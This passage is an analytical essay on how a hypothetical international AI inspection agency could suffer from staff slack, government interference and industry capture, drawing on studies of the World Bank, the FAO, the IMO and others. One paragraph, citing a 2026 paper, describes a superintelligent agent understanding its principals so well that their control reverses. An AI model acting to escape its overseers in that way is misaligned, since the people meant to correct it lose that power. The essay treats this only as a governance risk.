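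Governments can also wait for complaints from companies, campaigners or other outsiders, which researchers call "fire alarms". This takes governments little effort because other people do the monitoring. In AI inspection, however, most complaints would be that inspectors were too strict. A developer whose model failed an unfair test would complain to its government immediately, but it would say nothing if a dangerous model passed a careless test, and the public would probably never find out. If the board relied on complaints, its inspectors would soon learn that leniency causes them less trouble.

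When all this fails, governments can cut the budget, dismiss people or take the authority back. These are crude ways to discipline an inspectorate. Cutting the budget in response to poor inspections would also mean fewer of them. Closing the agency would end inspections altogether, and its staff would know that, so they might not take the threat seriously.

### Why complete control is wasteful

Hawkins and his co-authors use the term "agency losses" for both the damage from slack and the money and time spent on supervision. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that pooling their inspections is worth 100 to the member states before any losses.

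| Spending on oversight | Loss from slack | Total cost | Value left to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

Governments do best with moderate oversight. Suppose the first 10 units spent on oversight prevent 30 units' worth of slack, but the next 30 prevent only 20 more. Governments that insisted on near-perfect control would then be worse off than those that tolerated a fair amount of slack. So an auditor who finds some slack in an agency has not shown that its member governments supervise it badly.

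Oversight can make officials' work worse, but the table treats it only as an expense. Dan Honig's *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, on organizations that deliver foreign aid, finds that tight management control of field staff has negative effects, particularly in unpredictable environments. Politicians who tighten control to improve results may therefore worsen them. Inspecting a new kind of AI model is very unpredictable work, so the last row of the table may be too generous.

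The table also assumes that the members act together. A country that receives 1% of the benefit would gain only 0.3 from oversight that prevents 30 of slack, so it would not pay 10 for that oversight alone. Each government would prefer to have another government read the audit reports. The members could therefore end up in the top row even though they would all prefer the middle one. This is a good reason to write the oversight budget into the treaty.

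### Governments that disagree

An agent with several principals may be unable to satisfy them all, however hard it works. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) gives the example of a public utility in a developing country. Commercial customers want it to cover its costs, while poor households and their politicians want cheap service for everyone. Many such utilities lose a lot of money and still deliver unreliable service, which looks like laziness or incompetence from outside.

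Gutner (2005), in *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance*, found a similar problem behind the World Bank's uneven environmental record. States sometimes give an organization complex tasks that conflict with each other or are hard to build into its routines, which she calls antinomic (contradictory) delegation. A bank that must finance roads and dams and also protect forests will disappoint someone with nearly every loan.

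The example agency's only mission is to make breaches known, but even that contains a conflict. To prove that a model can help design a biological weapon, the agency might have to publish details that would help someone build one. If it withholds them, the accused government can call the finding baseless. The staff would not be slacking in either case, and closer supervision would not help them choose.

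Gutner adds that an organization may be an agent at one stage of its work and a principal at another. The example agency would become a principal whenever it hired an outside laboratory to run a test. Its members would then be supervising an agency that itself had trouble supervising the laboratory.

Disagreement among governments also affects who can give orders. In late 2002 and early 2003 the United States pressed UN inspectors hard to report that Iraq was in material breach of its disarmament obligations, with very little success. The inspectors came from the IAEA and from UNMOVIC, a commission that the Security Council had set up to carry out inspections in Iraq. Some commentators concluded that they were incompetent or biased. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, argues that these critics had misidentified the principal, which was the Security Council as a whole.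 The Council could pass a resolution only with nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Washington could not change the inspectors' instructions alone, so they were doing their job when they ignored its wishes.

*Delegation under anarchy*, which Tierney co-wrote with three others, uses weapons inspectors in Iraq as an example of agents with wide discretion but little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members kept pressing them for specific results. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the pressure was constant but didn't work. In any case, an observer who judged the inspectors' autonomy by how often Washington contacted them would have reached a different conclusion from one who judged it by their reports.

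Disagreement among board members can paralyse an agency's staff, but it can also give them more freedom. Suppose that overruling an inspection finding takes two-thirds of the example agency's 35-member board, or 24 votes. A finding that 23 members dislike will stand if the other 12 support it. A secretariat that knows this can choose a position that those 12 will support.

### What researchers have found

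The best-known test of the theory concerns the World Bank. In *Delegation to International Organizations*, Nielson and Tierney (2003) asked why the Bank had drifted from member states' wishes on the environment and how states could bring it back. They examined several institutional reforms and the Bank's lending patterns from 1980 to 2000. Comparing what the Bank did before and after governments changed its rules provides better evidence than a single story of failure. But the study covers only one organization, and many other things changed over those twenty years, including public opinion and the loans borrowers requested.

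Gutner (2005), in *World Bank Environmental Reform*, agreed that principal-agent models were promising but questioned how new Nielson and Tierney's model was and criticized its methods and data. Nielson and Tierney (2005) defended their work in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*. Both sides saw promise in such models, so their dispute did little to settle whether a rival theory would have explained the World Bank's lending better.

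The economists Roland Vaubel and Axel Dreher take a harsher view. In Lall's summary of their work, officials use the freedom that poor monitoring gives them to pursue bigger budgets and more influence at their governments' expense. Growth in an organization's budget or staff is weak evidence for this, since governments may have given it more to do. Lall points out that officials who want a bigger budget have a reason to perform well, because governments prefer to fund organizations that work. This incentive depends on governments being able to tell good work from bad.

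*When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) is the best source for comparing many organizations. The researchers coded inspection reports on 16 UN bodies, one of them at two different dates, to find combinations of features that went with slack. Eleven of the 17 cases showed slack. In nine of those, the staffing rules favored the secretariat over governments, and the body also either gave outside groups wide access or had both a vague mandate and authority spread across many departments. The IAEA, which most resembles the example agency, had none of these features and was among the six cases without notable slack.

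Slack is difficult to observe, so Heldt and colleagues inferred it from how governments reacted: whether they hired an evaluator, set up a monitoring committee, or cut budget or staff. They acknowledge that governments do these things for other reasons too. The measure also misses any slack that governments never noticed, and it does not track performance very closely. The FAO showed little slack, even though it was one of the worst performers in the donor ratings that Lall compared. This is probably both because the measure is poor and because an organization can perform badly without escaping anyone's control.

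One of their examples shows how easily losing a vote can be mistaken for slack. In 2011 UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, admitted Palestine as a member. The American government blamed the secretariat, stopped paying its dues and later left. But UNESCO's executive board, made up of member states, had backed the admission. By Tierney's reasoning, the principal had made its choice and the United States had been outvoted.

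The WHO also complicates the theory because it is hardly a single agent. It has six regional offices, and the governments of each region choose their own regional director. The political scientist Erin Graham, in a study of the WHO as a "collective agent", argues that this fragmentation limits how far governments can control it. An instruction from the member states to headquarters may never reach the regional offices that must carry it out. After UN inspectors reported in 1993 that the WHO was falling short in improving local health systems, members froze its regular budget and major donors cut their funding. Such cuts affect offices that followed instructions as well as those that didn't. Heldt and her co-authors add that the head of a decentralized organization can blame its subunits when something goes wrong. The example agency would risk the same problems if it opened regional inspectorates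 whose chiefs were chosen by the governments they inspected.

### Members who cannot check the findings

Most of these tools depend on a government's ability to recognize bad work, which few of the example agency's members would have. Suppose the inspectors report that a new model gives no substantial help in building a biological weapon. A delegate from Uruguay who has only a 40-page summary could not check this. Checking it would require biologists, engineers who know how to draw out abilities that a model does not readily show, a lot of computing power, and access to the model.

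*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes an extreme version of the problem, in which the agent is a superintelligent authority. Delegation works when principals can monitor an agent, judge its performance and take back its authority, but that relationship could reverse if the agent understood them far better than they understood it. A human-staffed agency would be a much milder case, since outside experts could follow its reasoning if they were funded to do so.

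The expertise would also be very unevenly spread. The United States and China have the engineers and computers to check the findings, but nearly all the inspections would be of their own companies, so they would often benefit when an inspector was careless. They would challenge harsh findings with sophisticated technical arguments, and the other 33 board members would have no way to tell which arguments were sound.

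In the earlier illustration, if delegates understand so little that spending 10 on oversight cuts the loss from slack only from 60 to 55, and spending 40 cuts it only to 45, the total costs of spending 0, 10 and 40 become 60, 65 and 85. Leaving the agency alone is then the cheapest option. Governments could therefore neglect it for sensible reasons, and urging them to give it more attention would achieve little.

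Governments need to get more from the oversight they can do. The board could have a small technical staff that does not report to the director-general, and could pay two outside laboratories to repeat one examination in ten, chosen by lot. Delegates could then see whether the three teams reached different answers, even if they didn't understand the test. The treaty would have to require developers to give the laboratories access, and companies would resist this because every extra team is another chance for a model to leak. Even so, repeating a few examinations thoroughly seems a better use of money than making inspectors write longer reports on all of them.

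### What officials want

Barnett and Finnemore object that the theory cannot predict anything until someone specifies what the agent wants. Economists usually apply it to lawyers or doctors, who have their own interests before any client arrives. But governments create an international organization and write its mission, so it is unclear where its separate interests would come from. Scholars of American government, starting with William Niskanen, assumed that bureaucracies want bigger budgets and more territory. Barnett and Finnemore reply that many officials at NATO and at the OSCE, a European security body, opposed the expansion of their own organizations. They accept that officials care about resources, but field studies also show that staff argue over their goals and take many of those goals from their professions.

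Rationalists answer that the theory never required agents to be greedy. Hawkins and colleagues say that it makes no particular assumption about preferences and works equally well for selfish agents and for altruists with limited knowledge. Researchers use some other source to determine what the agent wants, and the theory then explains how far the agent can go before its principal stops it.

This answer works, but it makes the theory less ambitious. If researchers assign preferences after seeing what an organization did, they can explain any outcome. To assign them beforehand, they need an account of where preferences come from, and bureaucratic culture is one of the obvious candidates. The two views are then fairly compatible, since culture explains what staff want and delegation explains how far they can pursue it before governments stop them.

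The order matters for the example agency because its staff might want opposite things. An engineer who hopes to work for an AI company next will be tempted to go easy on it. Another may have joined because she thinks nobody should build such models, and will be tempted to find breaches that aren't there. The board should recheck models that passed if it expects inspectors to be too lenient, and models that failed if it expects them to be too harsh.

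## The view that governments misuse the bodies they create

The political scientist Ranjit Lall thinks governments do more damage to international organizations than the organizations' own staff do. In Lall's account, governments set up an organization for a common purpose and later press it to serve their separate interests. If Lall is right, closer supervision by governments could make an oversight agency worse.

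Lall disagrees mainly with Vaubel and Dreher, who expect independent officials to enrich themselves, and less with other principal-agent theorists. In a footnote to a draft of the 2017 article, Lall conceded that most of these others claim only that independent officials may do things governments did not expect or want, which could improve or worsen performance.

### Why governments change their minds

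Lall accepts that officials have goals of their own, such as budgets and influence, but argues that these usually give them a reason to do the job well. International officials are not elected and can seldom force a government to do anything, so they need a reputation for good work if they want governments to listen. Lall also cites surveys and field studies in which officials shared their organization's aims. Some had joined because they believed in the work, and others came to believe in it later.

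This premise is weaker for the example agency. Few of its members could check the findings, so inspectors might earn a good reputation by being punctual and polite.

Governments' incentives change after they create an oversight body. When they negotiate the treaty, each wants honest inspectors because it wants to know what the others are doing. But if, five years later, the inspectors are about to fail a model from one country's leading developer, that country's government would prefer them to be less honest. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that a plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a finance minister may sincerely promise low inflation and then want cheap credit before an election. Many countries deal with this by letting an independent central bank set interest rates.

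Governments can try the same remedy with an international organization, but it is harder to enforce. A central bank can appeal to national courts and a parliament, but no court can make a government leave an international agency alone. Other member states could object, but each would prefer that another do it.

A government that breaks the rules damages both the organization and its own reputation, so founders look for a balance between independence and control. Lall argues that they often misjudge it because they cannot foresee which future decisions will hurt them. Amending the treaty usually takes a large majority, so a government facing such a decision goes around the rules instead. This is why autonomy written into the rules (de jure) can differ so much from autonomy in practice (de facto).

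Lall judges autonomy by whether staff set the agenda, whether a single government can block decisions, and whether the organization has funding from non-government sources. If written rules cannot secure autonomy, Lall proposes that allies and technically difficult work can. Charities, businesses and other organizations that work closely with an agency can lobby governments on its behalf, publicize interference and supply funds. Technical difficulty helps because delegates who cannot follow a proposal have trouble seeing how it would hurt their country.

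### When interference pays

In an example with invented numbers, a government gains 3 a year from an honest agency because it learns whether its rivals are keeping to the safety limits. One year the inspectors are about to report a breach by that government's own leading developer. If the government gets the director-general to soften the finding, it gains 10 once. Everyone then stops trusting the agency, so it is worth nothing to that government from the next year on.

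Whether the government interferes depends on how much it cares about the future. Let d be the weight it puts on next year compared with this year, a number between 0 and 1. A gain of 3 next year is worth 3d today, the same gain a year later is worth 3d², and so on. These add up to 3d/(1 − d), so the government holds back if

10 < 3d/(1 − d).

The government leaves the finding alone at d = 0.8, where the right side is 12, but interferes at d = 0.7, where the right side is 7. Its choice changes at about d = 0.77.

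A belief that AI will soon decide the balance of power lowers d, because the government expects fewer years in which the agency will matter. Suppose it would normally give next year a weight of 0.95. If it sees a 10% chance each year that one country will win the contest for good and make the agency irrelevant, d falls to about 0.86. The future is then worth about 18, and the government still holds back. If it puts the chance at 20%, d falls to 0.76, the future is worth only 9.5, and the government interferes. The belief also increases the temptation to interfere, since a delay to the country's best developer looks like a strategic defeat. If softening the finding were worth 30, d would have to be above 0.9 for the government to hold back.

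But a government that expects very powerful AI may also fear losing control of it, and would then value honest inspection more. If the agency were worth 6 a year to that government, its future value would be 14 even at d = 0.7, and the government would refrain from misusing it. A lot depends on whether governments fear their rivals or the technology more.

The illustration also assumes that everyone finds out about the interference. If the government has a 50% chance of keeping it secret, its expected loss at d = 0.8 drops from 12 to 6, so it interferes.

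### How strong states get around the rules

Governments more often distort an organization gradually than wreck it with a single act, and the other members tolerate the distortion. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, explains why members might do so. He uses "informal governance" to mean unwritten rules and shared expectations that substantially change or replace what a treaty provides.

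Stone distinguishes three kinds of power. A state has structural power if it has attractive alternatives to the organization and would hurt the other members by using them. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels, for instance by privately lobbying the organization's head. The United States has 17% of the votes in the IMF but "runs the show", in the words of a summary of Stone's research by PONARS Eurasia, an academic network.

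A state that could easily leave an international body cannot convincingly promise to obey a rule that badly hurts it, while weaker states can because they have nowhere better to go. Stone argues that the two sides therefore make an unspoken exchange. Weaker states get more formal power than their strength would earn them, which they use in ordinary times. In return, they let the strong state take temporary control when its most important interests are at stake.

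The exchange works only if interference carries a moderate penalty, usually bad publicity. If there is no penalty, interference becomes routine and weaker members lose their reason to stay. If the penalty is too high, the strong state goes elsewhere. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* gives an example of each danger. The IMF leaned so far towards American preferences that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. The United States sidelined the UN Security Council when the Council would not support its policies in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

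Lall and Stone would give the founders of an AI agency different advice. Lall regards interference as the main obstacle to good work, while Stone thinks some interference is necessary to have strong states as members. The United States and China might both refuse to join an agency they could not influence, so its founders may have to accept slightly biased inspections or have none.

Governments can pressure an executive with broad discretion much more easily than a judge. Judges have to justify their decisions with legal reasoning, so a government that pressures them is visibly breaking the rules. If a director-general could decide alone to postpone an inspection, governments would probably often press for a delay.

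Departures from the rules do not always serve powerful governments. Stone reports that Kleine, who studied lawmaking in the European Union, found informal practices that helped governments facing serious trouble at home and discouraged others from inventing excuses. The example agency might need similar practices, because a government with a real emergency has no honest way to ask for an exception if every exception looks like corruption.

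Stone expects the most informality where one state dominates and its interests change quickly. Two states lead in AI, and they might watch each other closely enough to keep the agency honest. They might also agree to ignore lenient inspections of each other's companies.

### Loans for votes

Interference is hard to document because the people involved want to hide it. The economists Axel Dreher and Jan-Egbert Sturm and the political scientist James Vreeland found a way to look for its effects. Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms and then have to step down. A poor country that holds one of these seats has a vote that rich countries care about. Those rich countries also have great influence over the IMF, which pays its loans in instalments and can stop the payments if a borrower disappoints.

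In 1990 Yemen, then on the UN Security Council, did not support the use of force against Iraq. The American secretary of state told Yemen's ambassador that this was the most expensive vote he had ever cast. The United States cut off 70 million dollars in aid, and Yemen went six years without an IMF programme, though it seriously needed one.

*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) tested whether this was part of a pattern, using data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries took part in IMF programmes in 34% of the years when they held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council and in 28% of other years. Among low- and middle-income countries, the gap was more than ten percentage points. Controlling for lasting differences between countries reduced the overall gap to about four points, but it remained statistically significant.

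The timing makes this good evidence, because participation rose while a country was on the Council and returned to normal the year after. Turns on the Council depend heavily on regional rotation, so a sudden need for money is unlikely to explain why a country got its seat. During the Cold War, the pattern appeared among countries outside the two main military alliances, whose votes were worth buying. The favouritism had limits, since loans to Council members were no larger than other loans, but they did seem to come with fewer conditions.

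*Development aid and international politics* (2009), by the same researchers, found a similar pattern at the World Bank. Across 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, temporary Council members received more projects, but again not larger loans. Neither study observed anyone making a deal, and some governments may have used their two years of prominence to ask for more. A political motive also doesn't prove that a loan was a bad one.

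The results still matter for the example agency because they suggest that a government can reward a vote in one organization with favours from another. A country on the board that badly needed a loan might care little whether an American or Chinese developer had broken the safety limits, while the developer's government might care a great deal. That government could easily buy the country's vote by helping it get a loan from another organization, and the agency's accounts would not show the exchange.

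Outsiders would also struggle to detect the trade. By a rough calculation, an investigator would need more than 900 cases in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as small as 28% versus 34%. An agency that made 40 inspections a year would take over 40 years to produce enough cases for both groups.

### What Lall measured

The lending studies show favouritism, but they don't show whether it makes an organization worse at its job. To find out, Lall compared 53 organizations, including five public-private partnerships and two non-governmental bodies in which governments play a large part.

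The performance ratings came from assessments of the organizations by Britain, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark between 2008 and 2013. Most of these assessments considered results, costs and management, and the British and Australian ones also covered transparency. The five governments' ratings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.49. They also correlated at 0.44 on average with surveys that included governments and other groups in developing countries. Both findings make it less likely that the donors were simply rewarding organizations that follow their wishes.

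To measure autonomy in practice, Lall surveyed the heads of all 53 organizations. The survey asked whether permanent staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda, and how the governing body usually makes decisions. Lall took two more indicators from financial records: the share of contributions from outside governments and the share of income the organization earned itself. Each indicator runs from 0 to 1, which gives a six-point scale. Lall then scored the written rules on the same six indicators.

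Lall tested five hypotheses, controlling for the organization's age, the size of its staff and whether it had field offices.

| Lall's hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Autonomy in practice has a strong positive link with performance. | Each extra point of autonomy went with an average rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. |
| Autonomy on paper has a weak positive link with autonomy in practice. | The correlation was 0.35. |
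| Autonomy on paper has a weak positive link with performance. | Each extra point went with an average rating 0.02 higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. |
| Deep alliances with well-matched partners increase autonomy in practice. | Each extra point on a four-point scale of alliances went with about 0.24 more points of autonomy. |
| Technically complex work increases autonomy in practice. | Organizations whose staff did their own research had about 0.69 more points of autonomy. |

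In the separate tests for each donor, the coefficient on autonomy in practice was 1.07 for Britain, 1.21 for Australia, 0.56 for the Netherlands and 0.69 for Sweden. The donors used different rating scales, so these coefficients are not directly comparable, but all four were statistically significant at the 1% level. The coefficient for Denmark was 0.16 and not significant, perhaps because Denmark rated only 17 of the organizations. None of the coefficients for autonomy on paper was significant.

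Lall is probably too pessimistic in concluding that stronger formal safeguards are unlikely to improve performance. Lall describes the correlation of 0.35 between formal autonomy and autonomy in practice as statistically insignificant, but by a standard test, a correlation that large among 53 organizations would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. Written rules seem to help somewhat, though they leave most of the variation in autonomy in practice unexplained. Autonomy in practice and the three controls together account for only about 22% of the variation in average ratings.

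Good performance could also lead governments to give an organization more freedom. Private donors may prefer successful organizations too, and their money counts towards the autonomy score. Lall tried to rule this out by using only the part of autonomy that technical complexity predicts. That part was still linked to performance, but the method works only if complexity affects performance solely through autonomy. One of Lall's two measures of complexity is the share of senior managers with a relevant graduate qualification. Qualified managers might well run an organization better whether or not governments leave them alone, and Lall advises caution about this test.

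### Two food agencies

The World Food Programme kept the autonomy it had on paper, but the FAO did not. A senior official told Lall, "The rules say one thing, but member states do something else." Under the FAO's constitution, the director-general proposes policies and drafts the budget, and the governing bodies can decide most questions by majority. In practice, committees of government delegates propose the main policies, and members almost always decide by consensus.

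The large food exporters, above all the United States, supported the FAO's aims at first but then began to worry that helping hungry countries would reduce their own exports. They blocked proposals for a world food reserve, and in 1954 they won guidelines that barred food aid from displacing commercial imports. After decolonization, developing countries gained influence and asked for more aid and more field programmes. Rich countries responded by reducing, delaying or withholding their contributions. The FAO ended up mostly collecting statistics, giving advice and writing voluntary codes, none of which threatened any country's interests.

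The World Food Programme's staff write its plans and budget, and its board approves nearly all of their proposals unchanged. During the Cold War, the staff pushed through projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam over the objections of the United States, the largest donor. Administration has made up about 7% of the Programme's spending since it began, compared with roughly a fifth at the FAO for most of its history.

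Lall attributes much of the difference to allies. The Programme works with about 1,250 non-governmental organizations, which hand out its food. When it wanted to buy food near the people who needed it, the US government objected, because the older system gave American farmers an outlet for their surpluses. Charities such as CARE and Save the Children lobbied in the United States and helped change the government's position. The FAO has many partners too, but Lall judges 58% of those partnerships purely symbolic.

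The comparison is persuasive about how interference works, but less so about what prevents it. Non-government funding cannot explain much of the difference between the two bodies, since it made up 15% of contributions at the Programme and 12% at the FAO. Governments may have left the Programme alone partly because delivering food in an emergency is popular, while changing a country's farm policy leaves some people worse off.

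In the 2023 book, Lall adds case studies of the third Rome food agency and four health bodies: the WHO, UNAIDS, the vaccine alliance Gavi, and the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The book also gives officials a more active role in protecting themselves. They build alliances through their daily operations and take on tasks that governments find hard to monitor. Lall calls this combination "alliances and stealth". Principal-agent theorists see the same hidden work as an opportunity for slack. One chapter addresses the worry that effective institutions might become unaccountable.

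### Does this apply to AI inspection?

More than three-quarters of the organizations in the 2017 study worked in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. Aid donors rated them, mostly on the work that donors pay for. More freedom lets an aid agency send food where people are hungriest. Lall's results cannot show that an inspectorate's work would improve in the same way if it could pick its own targets and reach its own verdicts, because that is a different kind of power.

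Inspection also threatens governments more than food aid does. A food project in Cuba annoyed Washington but did it little harm. An AI inspector could delay the work of a country's most valuable company or see models that its armed forces use. Stone observes that European governments rely more on informal methods in security policy than in trade, and AI inspection would be largely a security matter. So Lall's main claim, that governments are the greater danger, may apply even more strongly to an AI agency than to the bodies in the study.

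But the protections Lall identifies would probably be weaker for an AI oversight body. The American and Chinese governments have their own experts, so technical difficulty would not stop them from interfering. Allies would be harder to find because the richest candidates are the companies the body would inspect. Universities and safety groups could help publicize interference, but they have far fewer resources than the World Food Programme's partners, which together spent more than 80 times as much as the Programme itself.

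Lall's measure also leaves out access to facilities. The example agency could set its own agenda, earn its own money and decide by majority, and still be kept out of a data centre because the host government had declared the site a military secret.

### A security power in dispute

A recent American case shows how hard it can be to tell a security measure from a punishment. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. The Next Web, in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

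Two courts then reached conflicting results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different law. One judge dissented, but the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. It found "ample support" for the label, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

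On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that officials skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In late November Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

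The two designations rest on different laws, so both rulings could be right. But judges with sworn evidence and the power to demand documents disagreed on whether the government had acted properly, and an international agency would have much less evidence. Suppose a developer tells the agency's inspectors that its country's defence ministry asked it to remove a safety limit, and a month later the ministry bans the company from public contracts on security grounds. The inspectors could not prove that the ban was retaliation, and other companies would learn to tell them less.

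The treaty could require governments to give notice and written reasons before acting against a company that had recently given evidence to the agency. A government could still cite security, but other members could compare its written reasons with what it said later.

### Making interference more expensive

If Lall is right that written safeguards do little by themselves, the useful ones are those that expose interference. The inspectors could send each finding to every member state at the same time, before any government could ask for changes. Staff could also log every contact from a government about an open case, and the agency could publish the log a year later.

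Stone's work suggests also giving strong states a legal way to delay inspections. Each government might be allowed to postpone one inspection a year by 30 days if it did so publicly. A developer could use the month to hide something, but the other members would know about the delay, and the government would have less reason to ask for a secret one.

In the earlier illustration, a government with d = 0.8 interfered when the chance of discovery was 50%. If simultaneous findings and published logs raised that chance to 90%, its expected loss would be 10.8, slightly more than the 10 it stood to gain, so it would not interfere. At d = 0.7 it would interfere even if discovery were certain. Publicity can therefore restrain a government that expects to need the agency for years, but not one that thinks the contest over AI is nearly finished.

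## The view that AI companies would come to control their inspector

The outside allies that Lall recommends could endanger an AI agency. If the agency relied on AI companies to protect it from governments, the companies might come to control it instead.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of this danger in 1971, arguing that industries usually acquire their own regulation and benefit most from it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Stigler and argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

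Stigler's argument holds even when the public loses far more than the industry gains. Suppose five developers would each save 200 million dollars a year if the example agency dropped its most demanding test, while the added risk would cost the public 4 billion dollars a year. Spread over eight billion people, that loss is 50 cents each, too little to justify the time most of them would need to find out that the test exists. Each company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars to get rid of the test, and five companies can easily coordinate.

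Companies may also want rules that are too strict. A test that costs 50 million dollars is a nuisance to a large developer but could keep a new rival out of the market. Many people who accuse AI companies of capture have this in mind. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, found that most of the AI policy experts they interviewed in early 2024 instead feared weak rules or none at all.

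### What counts as proof

The Harvard professors Carpenter and Moss (2013) call regulation captured only if the industry deliberately and repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. By this standard, a regulator is not captured merely because it does something that a company likes. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they wrote this definition because most people who allege capture make no serious attempt to prove what caused it.

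"The public interest" is hard to define, so Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that observers could look for it in the laws a regulator is supposed to apply. For the example agency, that means the treaty. If the agency set its threshold just above every existing model, an accuser would have to show that the treaty called for a lower one, that companies had asked for the higher one, and that the agency would not have chosen it anyway. Drafts from before and after the agency's meetings with companies would be good evidence.

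Capture also varies in degree. When it is strong, the public would be better off without the regulation. When it is weak, the regulation still helps, but less than it should. Moss and Carpenter conclude that compelling evidence no longer supports the older belief that powerful firms inevitably capture their regulators. An AI agency that companies had weakened might still catch some breaches, so closing it could easily be a mistake.

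Mattli and Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation*, argue that special interests can hijack regulation more easily at the global level than anywhere else. In their account, whether this happens depends on how open the institution is and how broad the public demand for regulation is. Openness alone is not enough, because a formally open institution remains inaccessible in practice if only narrow interests are pressing for change, as a review in *Journal of Global Analysis Vol. 3 No. 2* explains.

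Public demand for AI oversight was broad in the autumn of 2026. It will probably be much narrower when an agency committee meets to approve the eighth revision of a testing manual, but AI companies will still send representatives to the meeting.

### Four routes to control

Lobbying is the most visible way AI companies could gain control of their inspector. According to Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Their interviewees also described companies trying to raise the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that such efforts will continue, partly because AI companies choose leaders who believe in the benefits of building advanced AI.

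A company can also control what the inspectors know. It might withhold the records of a training run, or send 40,000 pages of them a week before the deadline. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the second tactic information capture. A company could instead offer the agency a ready-made safety test, with software and a manual, and the agency might adopt the test without asking which dangers it leaves out.

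A shared outlook can lead inspectors to favour a company even when nobody pressures them. Wei and colleagues describe "cultural capture", in which officials and company staff have the same friends, background or sense of who deserves respect. An inspector who studied with a developer's head of safety, or used to work for the developer, may accept an explanation that she would question from a stranger.

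The last route is for companies to win over member states, rather than the agency's staff, so that those states vote in the industry's favour. A developer might promise a data centre to a country with a seat on the board, or lend a small country an engineer to join its delegation. The result can look the same as a government misusing the agency for its own ends. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, it is capture by industry only if the companies initiated it.

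### Ships and their flags

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that makes safety and pollution rules for ships, is the best-known example of this last route. Shipowners can choose the country where they register a ship, and many choose an open registry, which accepts foreign owners and charges them fees. In 2018 the anti-corruption group Transparency International reported that five countries with open registries (Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas) held 52% of the world's fleet. Even a small group of countries can block an amendment to the IMO's main treaty on pollution from ships if together they have half of the world's tonnage.

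Companies also sit on national delegations. In 2017 the research group InfluenceMap found that 31% of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives on their delegations. A private company in Virginia, International Registries, runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry. The New York Times reported in 2021 that when the islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to the IMO in 2015 to ask for climate targets, he found the company's representatives in his country's seat and reluctant to give it up.

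In the IMO's defence, governments choose their own delegates, and people who have run ships know which rules will work at sea. Its later record also suggests that industry does not fully control it. In 2021 the Marshall Islands, still one of the largest registries, proposed a levy of 100 dollars on each tonne of greenhouse gas from shipping. Two years later the members agreed to aim for net-zero emissions by around 2050. In April 2025 they voted 63 to 16 to approve a fuel standard with charges for ships that miss it.

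But in October 2025 they voted 57 to 49 to postpone adopting the standard for a year. The American government had threatened the standard's supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions. The main international shipowners' association had backed the plan, though some large owners opposed it. Lall's account of governments misusing organizations explains that vote better than Stigler's does.

### Mining the seabed

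The International Seabed Authority decides who may mine the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its treaty requires it to protect marine life but also to organize mining for the benefit of humanity, which gives it a reason to want mining companies to succeed. Each company needs a member state to sponsor it, which can be very small. The Canadian firm now called The Metals Company works through Nauru, which has about 12,000 people. In 2019 the firm's chief executive addressed the Authority's council from Nauru's seat.

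In 2022 the New York Times reported, based on emails and other internal documents, that from 2007 the secretariat had given the firm's executives data on valuable sites. The Authority was reserving those sites for developing countries, and the firm later gained access to some of them through its island partners. Michael Lodge, then Secretary-General, had also appeared in one of the firm's promotional videos.

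The secretariat and the company denied wrongdoing. The Authority could hardly avoid working closely with contractors, because they do most of the surveying, and member states take the final decisions. The Authority has also set aside almost two million square kilometres of the Pacific seabed as protected areas.

In August 2024, the members voted 79 to 34 to replace Lodge with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer. The following April, The Metals Company asked the United States, which never joined the treaty, for permission to mine under American law. At the start of 2026, the Authority still had not approved any commercial mining. Its members had not finished the rules for it, and about 40 governments wanted a pause or a ban.

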